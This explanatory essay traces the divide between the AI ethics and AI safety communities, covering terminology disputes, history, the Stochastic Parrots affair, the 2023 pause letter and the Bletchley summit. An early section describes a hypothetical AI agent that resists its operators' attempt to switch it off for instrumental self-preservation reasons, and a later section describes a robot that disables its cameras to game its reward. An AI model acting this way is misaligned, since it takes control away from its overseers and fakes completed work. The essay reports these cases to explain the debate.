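# Why near-term harms and catastrophic-risk communities talk past each other about AI

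## Who are the two communities, and what does each worry about?

The AI ethics and AI safety communities are made up of researchers and advocates who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) can do serious harm. The AI ethics community works mainly on harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the abuse of workers. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control as AI systems grow more capable. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s and call them "two dominant yet divisive camps".

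Many outsiders first noticed the division in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI. It asked AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harm to society objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and passed over harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) opens with this exchange and points out that the tension was already several years old.

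### A hiring tool and an agent

A company that receives thousands of job applications might buy software to rank them. If the developers trained the software on the company's past hiring decisions, and the company mostly hired men, the software could learn to mark down CVs that look like women's. Nobody would have written a rule against women, and a qualified applicant who was rejected would have no way of knowing why. This example is hypothetical but standard. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, list hiring, loans and criminal justice as areas where AI systems disadvantage people unfairly, and attribute this to biased training data or the design of the model.

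Researchers in the AI ethics community have documented real cases of the same type. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites face-analysis software with unequal error rates, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that show racism towards speakers of a dialect. The community takes a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and rules around it. A researcher looking at the hiring tool would also ask who sold it, why the employer trusted it and what the rejected applicant can do about it.

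Suppose a company hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal without a person approving each one. The operators notice it doing something they didn't intend, try to switch it off, and find that it has already taken steps to prevent that.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasons for expecting a machine to behave this way. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold. Whatever its final goal, a system has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect the goal from change, because these help with nearly any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, each round making the next one easier. When the operators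 discover that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists. By then it may be so far ahead of them in planning and persuasion that they cannot regain control.

Badly stated goals and a reason to avoid shutdown are enough to make an AI agent troublesome. The argument that AI could end humanity also depends on runaway growth in intelligence, which is a forecast. Some people make that forecast with great confidence. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American public broadcaster NPR, presented Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping people out.

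The safety community also worries that people might misuse AI, which could be dangerous even if AI has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known chemical weapon.

### Present harm, catastrophic risk and existential risk

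Present harm is harm that AI systems already in use are doing to identifiable people or groups, such as the women the hiring tool rejects. Catastrophic risk is the chance of sudden or very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use the term only for extinction because, they say, most of the argument about AI concerns extinction.

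Writers on both sides use these words loosely. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in face analysis, criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues observe that she moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. On the other side, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who now warns of catastrophe, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. A well-known survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues does the same.

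A reader who thinks "catastrophic" and "existential" mean the same thing, and who finds extinction far-fetched, may also dismiss the risk of an AI-assisted chemical attack.

The two communities also use "existential" differently. According to Bristow and colleagues' glossary, the safety community uses it for the extinction of humanity, while the ethics community also uses it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a faulty welfare algorithm and still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

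### Why every label is contested

Most names for the two groups draw objections, usually with some reason. People often call the ethics community's concerns "near-term" or "short-term". Bristow and colleagues object that this is inaccurate, because discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can sound belittling, as though anyone who puts these problems first must be short-sighted. "Long-term", by contrast, implies that people who apply it to themselves have foresight. Bristow and colleagues think it is also probably inaccurate, because the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want may cause significant harm within a decade, if it has not already.

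Some members of the safety community also object to the term "long-term". A founding research director of the UK government's AI institute complains in the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the term implied existential risk was far off, when it may be a few years away.

"Ethics" is not much better as a name for one side only, because many people in the safety community also draw on ethical positions. These include longtermism, the moral view that positively influencing the far future is a key priority of our time, and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available.

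The most bitter dispute is over the meaning of "safety". Bristow and colleagues argue that if the word covers only extinction, then bias in a police system is not a safety issue, even for the people the police wrongly pick out. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that the definition determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. As evidence, they report that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. That number is low partly because they assigned each paper to a single field and put research on discrimination under ethics.

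According to the same blog post, safety researchers adopted the broad term "AI safety" around 2015 to make worry about extinction respectable by placing it beside ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The broad meaning then began to displace the original one, so some researchers started saying "AI existential safety" when they meant extinction risk.

Politicians have since made the word "safety" harder to use. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an open letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the speech's emphasis on opportunity and proposed "responsible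 AI" as the better term for efforts against harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

No neutral pair of names for the two communities has emerged. Bristow and colleagues capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to signal that they are describing stereotypes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience, but warns that the terms are "hotly contested" and that the borders between the communities are fluid.

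### Is research on bias a kind of safety research?

Perhaps the problem is having two fields at all. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that definition, work on the hiring tool and work on the agent are both safety research.

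Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to accept this definition when asked, but argue that people in the field often act as if it were false. Some organisations describe their purpose entirely in terms of future catastrophe, which amounts to a Catastrophic Conception of the field. Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that analyses hazards in aircraft or power stations. This Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work, even when the work is about catastrophe.

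They prefer the Safety Conception for two reasons. First, it makes better sense of what safety researchers do, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, so limiting the field to catastrophic risks would separate two effects of the same cause. Second, it should reduce more harm. The definition of a field influences who gets grants and whom governments consult, so if only catastrophic risks count, work on present harms gets lower priority before anyone has compared the merits.

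Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. The proposal was meant to ease the dispute between the communities, but ranking projects by the harm they prevent requires some estimate of how likely loss of control is. Bristow and colleagues identify that estimate as arguably one of the root differences between the communities.

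The enlarged field would not include all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on explanations owed to people whether or not the explanations prevent harm.

Fearnley and Habli approach the same question from engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" has stretched beyond this definition to include both systemic injustice and existential risk. The claim about injustice is easy to follow. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking on discrimination and the retraining of laid-off staff. The claim about existential risk is less convincing, because extinction would clearly harm human health. It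 rests on the other things "existential risk" covers, such as the loss of human agency. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the stretching is good or bad on balance.

### Other positions in the debate

Dividing people into two camps is a simplification. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and how much one country's restraint matters if others race ahead. Their answers do not line up neatly with the ethics and safety communities. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 experts they surveyed into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers because the usual two labels would have left some people out. As early as 2023, the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on the website Schneier on Security, distinguished people motivated by business revenue or national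 security from those who feared the far future and those alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes.

In 2026 the loudest opponents of both communities are people who want faster development. Some belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose movement that favours building AI as fast as possible. Others cite rivalry with China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts this race argument with the argument for slowing down and keeping control. The two arguments call for directly conflicting policies, yet many of the most powerful participants want to believe both.

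Another group thinks companies oversell AI. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of the technology industry, describes how firms such as OpenAI took up the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and made it "central to their marketing efforts". Many in the ethics community agree, but someone could accept this complaint about marketing without caring much about bias, or could think the systems are both oversold and very powerful.

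Populists regard AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense, a view Qureshi discussed with the writer Jasmine Sun in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. A few people have turned to violence, throwing a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Party affiliation does not predict people's positions on AI well either. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

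### What it means to talk past each other

The two communities talk past each other when they use the same word, such as "existential", for different things, or when one side answers a claim that the other did not make. Silva and Oduro recall an exchange from 2023 in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that extinction was not far off and that once it happened the other issues would "cease to even matter". He ranked the dangers but did not answer the question about surveillance. Critics of the safety community do something similar when they call language models "spicy autocorrect", an example from Bristow and colleagues. These critics are judging what a language model is, while the safety community's claim is about the autonomous agents that developers could build from one.

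Some hostile exchanges, however, are plain disagreements. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, said that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". An AI ethics researcher who thinks that outcome has a negligible chance can disagree with Hinton about the same claim.

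## How did they come to be separate?

Worry about machines that people could not control is older than either community. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that safety researchers still warn about. Good, Marvin Minsky and other early AI researchers expected human-level machines fairly soon. When the machines failed to appear, funding and interest fell during the "AI winter", and most of the field turned to systems that did one job.

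*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) dates the split to the period when most AI researchers came to treat human-level AI as a disreputable subject and a minority kept working on it.

At that point the division was within computer science and had little to do with bias or justice. Many of the people who later formed the ethics community came from other departments, such as law and sociology. They took up the subject because companies and governments had started using AI systems in courts, banks and hospitals.

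### The safety community builds its own institutions

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, began largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Yudkowsky wrote about self-improving machines and also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, and many prominent researchers say this work drew them into the field. Academics mostly stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says they thought the community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

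In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people had to work out how to control a machine much cleverer than themselves before they built one. Baum thinks the book's sober tone and public comments by celebrities such as Elon Musk won the subject serious consideration. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had also just begun to produce striking results, which made bold predictions about AI sound less far-fetched.

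In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed, including leading AI researchers, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The accompanying list of priorities covered jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability as well as the control of superintelligent machines, so someone who cared only about present harm could have signed the letter too.

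*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was another document that both sides could accept. They asked what could go wrong with a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. While trying out new ways to clean, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. These are small versions of the badly stated goals that worried Bostrom, and researchers could study them in an ordinary laboratory. Baum reports that Amodei considered the line between near-term and long-term problems unnecessary here, and that people from both factions praised the paper. However, it dealt only with accidents, and not with harms from using AI as intended, such as cleaners losing their jobs to the robot.

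The subject could have become an ordinary branch of computer science after that, but it stayed separate, largely because effective altruism supplied it with recruits, donors and places to publish. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university society, argues about the future on web forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

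Ahmed and colleagues studied four things that hold such a career together:

- Web forums and career advice. On LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rational thinking, members post and discuss research. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which takes its name from the length of a working life, encourages graduates to work on AI risk.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when AI will match human abilities. An early date makes the work urgent.
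- Research papers, which give the community's concerns a technical form.
- Prize competitions. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, and the fund collapsed with it. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled that some of the fund's money had paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. The professors saw it as one more grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it. Ahmed and colleagues had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever.

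Ahmed is a critic, but Transformer, whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety, gives a similar account. Federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so non-profit groups turned to donors with ties to effective altruism. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked people in the field why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, some replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

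### The ethics community grows out of law and social science

The early findings about bias came from people who studied systems already in public use. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record searches. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that risk scores American judges used wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. That year the *California Law Review* also published a long article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on how poorly discrimination law fits decisions made from data.

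Kate Crawford, of Microsoft's research arm, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, drew on all three in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016. They complained that there was no agreed method for assessing how AI systems affect people over time. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which would use philosophy, law, sociology and anthropology to study a system from its conception to its regulation. Researchers could also ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

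Crawford and Calo took one of their examples from a 2015 study of software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. The software generally worked well, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as people who had needed further care. An engineer would want to repair the model, but Crawford and Calo also wanted to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records.

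This is similar to the cleaning robot. In both cases a machine does what its makers' data or instructions imply, and somebody gets hurt. The two publications came out four months apart, and a researcher in 2016 could have treated their problems as one subject with two kinds of remedy.

Separate venues made exchange between the two communities less likely. Crawford and Calo welcomed a small workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, planned for November 2016 in New York. By 2018 the people around it had a full conference, now called FAccT, and AIES began the same year. According to Bo and colleagues, the ethics field settled on principles including fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and treated the experience of affected communities as central.

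The safety community founded no equivalent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, taking the ethics papers from the proceedings of the two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added to an existing collection by searching the output of 35 laboratories and other individual researchers. Young ethics researchers built careers by satisfying reviewers at FAccT, while young safety researchers could do so by impressing people on a forum, and neither group had much reason to learn what the other's judges considered good work.

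### An open quarrel by 2016

In a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford wrote that the warnings of Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences while developers were building sexism and racism into systems that sort people.

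In *Nature*, Crawford and Calo extended the complaint to thought experiments in general. They grouped the machine that destroys humanity with the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators were applying that problem to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo thought both kept people from asking more useful questions, such as whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said of computers that "they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world". Crawford and Calo did not measure how much attention extinction was taking from other issues.

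Crawford had allies with quite different motives. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared fear of future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He wanted people to worry less about AI and get on with building it, while Crawford wanted them to worry about something else. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, argued that superintelligence was more than 25 years away and did not deserve attention yet. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that a danger can be 25 years off and still worth preparing for. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that many people in the AI community had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence.

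Some people on the other side were equally dismissive. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) records claims that long-term problems dwarf near-term ones in importance. The reasoning, as Baum explains it, is that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them than people alive now. Someone who accepts this and thinks AI could end humanity will rank racial bias in sentencing far below extinction. Baum calls it ironic that opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle of equality.

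### Why the peacemakers changed little

Baum proposed a way to end the argument between "futurists", who wanted attention to go to radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who wanted it to go to existing and near-term AI. The proposal was to divide people instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who build it for its own sake. Futurists and presentists who cared about society could then work together to make concern for social effects normal among AI researchers, study technical problems that mattered in both time frames, and build up expertise in government.

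Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. People worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research directions, because these could greatly affect long-term outcomes. People worried about the present could draw on the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

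Both proposals are sensible, but the quarrel was worse four years later. No one has tested why, though Baum's text has some weaknesses. Baum advised starting with near-term issues partly because they were easier to win support for, and expected some of the people who took them up to come to care about the far future. A researcher who studies bias because bias is wrong could fairly see this as a recruitment plan. Baum also suggested writing laws in general terms so they would outlast changes in technology, such as a duty to choose the design "more beneficial to society", but people who disagree about what benefits society would also disagree about how to apply such a law.

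The researchers who tried to reconcile the two sides also had little to offer anyone who crossed over. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh at Cambridge centres for the study of AI's future and of existential risk. They did not control the grants, conferences or jobs on the ethics side. Baum noted that nanotechnology had gone through a similar division, so perhaps it was unrealistic to expect an article to end this one.

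In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas tried a more modest approach in *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. By then the worst damage to relations between the two communities had come from a dispute between one researcher and her employer, which had nothing to do with time frames.

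### Stochastic Parrots and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru was well known for her work with Joy Buolamwini on errors in face-analysis software. That autumn she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper asking whether language models, the programs that predict text and now power chatbots, could be too big.

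They gave several reasons for thinking so. Training the models used a lot of energy, and the environmental harm would fall on people who would gain little from them. The training text came from the web, where some people write far more than others. OpenAI had built one data set by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and a survey had found that two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The models also produce fluent text without any grasp of meaning, and readers supply the meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together word sequences according to their probability. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

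Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. What happened next is in dispute.

According to Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Reviewers found that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone who had taken part in the review. Google would not meet these conditions and accepted her resignation.

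Gebru said that she had been fired and had not resigned. She had written that if Google could not meet the conditions, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. Instead a manager ended her employment at once, citing an email to an internal women's group in which she had criticised the company's diversity efforts. Members of her team said that Google had often approved other papers at shorter notice.

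Both accounts agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google chose the date of her departure. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, but not for the decision itself. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. She had been searching her old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. The paper appeared at FAccT the next month, with Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

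Many in the ethics community concluded that a company would not tolerate serious criticism of its main product from its own staff. Exactly a year after leaving, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. By contrast, when Amodei and other prominent safety researchers left OpenAI in 2021, they founded a company, Anthropic, which studies the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) by building them. From then on, much of the safety community worked or had friends at companies that the ethics community regarded as the problem.

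Outsiders could easily miss all this. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts an admission by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Only months before joining, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

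### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) brought the quarrel to a much larger audience. The institute cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. In that paper, Bender and Gebru had argued nearly the opposite, that people come to harm when they mistake a text predictor for a mind.

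The paper's four listed authors answered within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Set side by side, the two lists of demands look like this:

| Demand | Future of Life Institute | Gebru and colleagues |
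|---|---|---|
| Ways to tell synthetic media from real | Yes | Yes |
| Developers answer for the harm their systems do | Yes, through legal liability | Yes |
| No leaving the decisions to unelected tech leaders | Yes | Yes, nor to academics who depend on industry money |
| Government regulation | Yes, with new authorities for AI | Yes, centred on transparency |
| Pause of at least six months | Yes | No |
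| Outside audits and tracking of large computing capacity | Yes | No |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of training data and model design | No | Yes |
| A say for the people whom AI systems affect most | No | Yes |

"No" here means only that the demand is missing. Gebru and colleagues did not argue against audits, for example.

Gebru and colleagues accused the institute of ignoring three present harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The first accusation is right, since the letter contains nothing on exploitation or data theft, or on discrimination. The second is mostly wrong, because the institute had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and wanted watermarks, as Gebru and colleagues had just acknowledged.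 On the third, the institute had objected to unelected tech leaders making the decisions but had not discussed who was getting rich.

Parts of the reply seem to misread the letter. Gebru and colleagues objected to the idea that society must adapt to a technological future that is already fixed, although the letter mainly asked for a halt. They also took offence at a footnote that lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, because eugenics has done actual harm. The institute had included it as an example of something society had rightly halted.

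The Future of Life Institute published its own defence, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), on the same day as the reply. Staff wrote that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were "deeply concerning", that work on them and on advanced AI was not mutually exclusive, and that the institute had supported the EU's AI Act and action by the US consumer protection agency. They told people who thought advanced AI was hype that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems. They also cited the chemical-weapons experiment with a drug-discovery system.

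Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave present harm a much larger place. The institute used the example of a credit score that discriminates against an ethnic group to show why outside audits were necessary, and asked governments to record incidents such as wrongful arrests based on face recognition. It also noted with disapproval that AI laboratories were cutting their ethics teams.

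The institute answered the charge that it did not care about the present, but its published answers of 31 March did not address the charges about stolen data or the influence of longtermism. Gebru and colleagues called the danger from more capable systems imaginary and hypothetical, but gave no reason to think that such systems could not be built or would stay under control. Their statement was short and written in three days, so a full argument may be too much to expect, but it contained nothing that would have changed a worried reader's mind.

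The letter's supporters were also more varied than the reply suggested. The signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed, and in the same week the centre asked the US consumer protection agency to stop new releases of GPT models. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had called the divide a mistake four years earlier, signed as well.

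### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

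The statement made no demands, so it gave the two communities nothing to agree on. The company leaders' signatures also changed the argument. A pause would have set their companies back, whereas the new statement committed them to nothing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised the earlier letter as lacking technical detail. Gebru objected that the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi asked why the companies kept releasing a technology that frightened them so much.

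Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also important and urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once. His reply addressed the charge of neglect but not Goudarzi's question, which only the companies could answer.

Häggström, who signed the pause letter, concluded that demands for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp in these exchanges. Häggström also found that safety researchers rarely complained about the actual work of ethics researchers, though this claim is based on conversations with people in Häggström's own camp. Ethics researchers might add that safety researchers have rich donors and influence with company founders, so they have less need to ask anyone to be quiet.

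### The TESCREAL criticism

Gebru and colleagues had called longtermism a dangerous ideology in their reply to the pause letter. During 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this into a broader theory about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task. They coined the word TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). Roughly, these movements hope to improve or transcend the human body, expect superintelligent machines, want to settle space, or try to reason and do good systematically.

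According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. The full paper appeared in *First Monday* in 2024.

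Torres had belonged to the movement for ten years and worked on AI safety. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres argued that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google bought DeepMind to make money, but Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had founded it because they thought superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history, and similar beliefs influenced the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres said that hardly anyone would be talking about AGI without these ideologies. Gebru's March 2023 statement had attributed the race to decisions "driven by the profit motive", so the emphasis had shifted considerably within a year.

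Critics first objected to grouping these movements together. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh wrote in 2023 that the theory resembled a conspiracy theory and overlooked the movements' progressive strands. Ozy Brennan complained in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about many things, including AI. That objection is persuasive on policy. Torres regards the effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future as more or less identical, but effective altruists want AI companies to slow down, while accelerationists want them to speed up.

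Another reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. The case for existential risk, as Häggström sets it out, rests on claims about how capable machines could become, how soon, and with what goals. None of these claims depends on wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely explain which claim is wrong.

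The historical part of the theory is the best supported. Supporters and critics of AI safety agree that a small network of people with shared beliefs helped to found the field and influenced several leading companies. The claim that eugenic attitudes explain the harm AI does today is much harder to support. The biased advertisements and court scores of 2013 to 2016 came from ordinary businesses that were not trying to build AGI, and data from an unequal society explains them well enough.

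### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had shared the one-sentence statement on social media and written that the government was looking at it "very carefully". On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government focused the agenda on frontier models and two dangers, misuse and loss of control. It acknowledged bias, misinformation and job losses but left them to international bodies and national governments that were already dealing with them.

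More than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and other organisations wrote to Sunak before the summit to call it a missed opportunity. They objected that it focused on remote existential risks and gave a handful of companies a privileged place, while leaving out the workers and communities AI already affected. They wrote that algorithms were already being used to sack people and decide who could have a loan. The government's division of labour might have been reasonable if the other bodies had had as much influence, but none of them could bring together heads of government and the chief executives of the AI companies.

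Present harms weren't wholly absent from the summit. One of the first day's discussions covered the effects of frontier AI on society, and the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentions fairness, privacy and bias as well as possible catastrophic harm. Not everyone in the safety community accepted the choice, either. According to the *FLI Open Letters* page, the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter a week before the summit with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against the use of risk-scoring algorithms in courts. They asked for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

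While the delegates met at Bletchley, US Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a father to go to prison because face recognition had picked out the wrong person. In the same speech she announced an American AI safety institute.

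## What does each side examine, and whose harm does it count?

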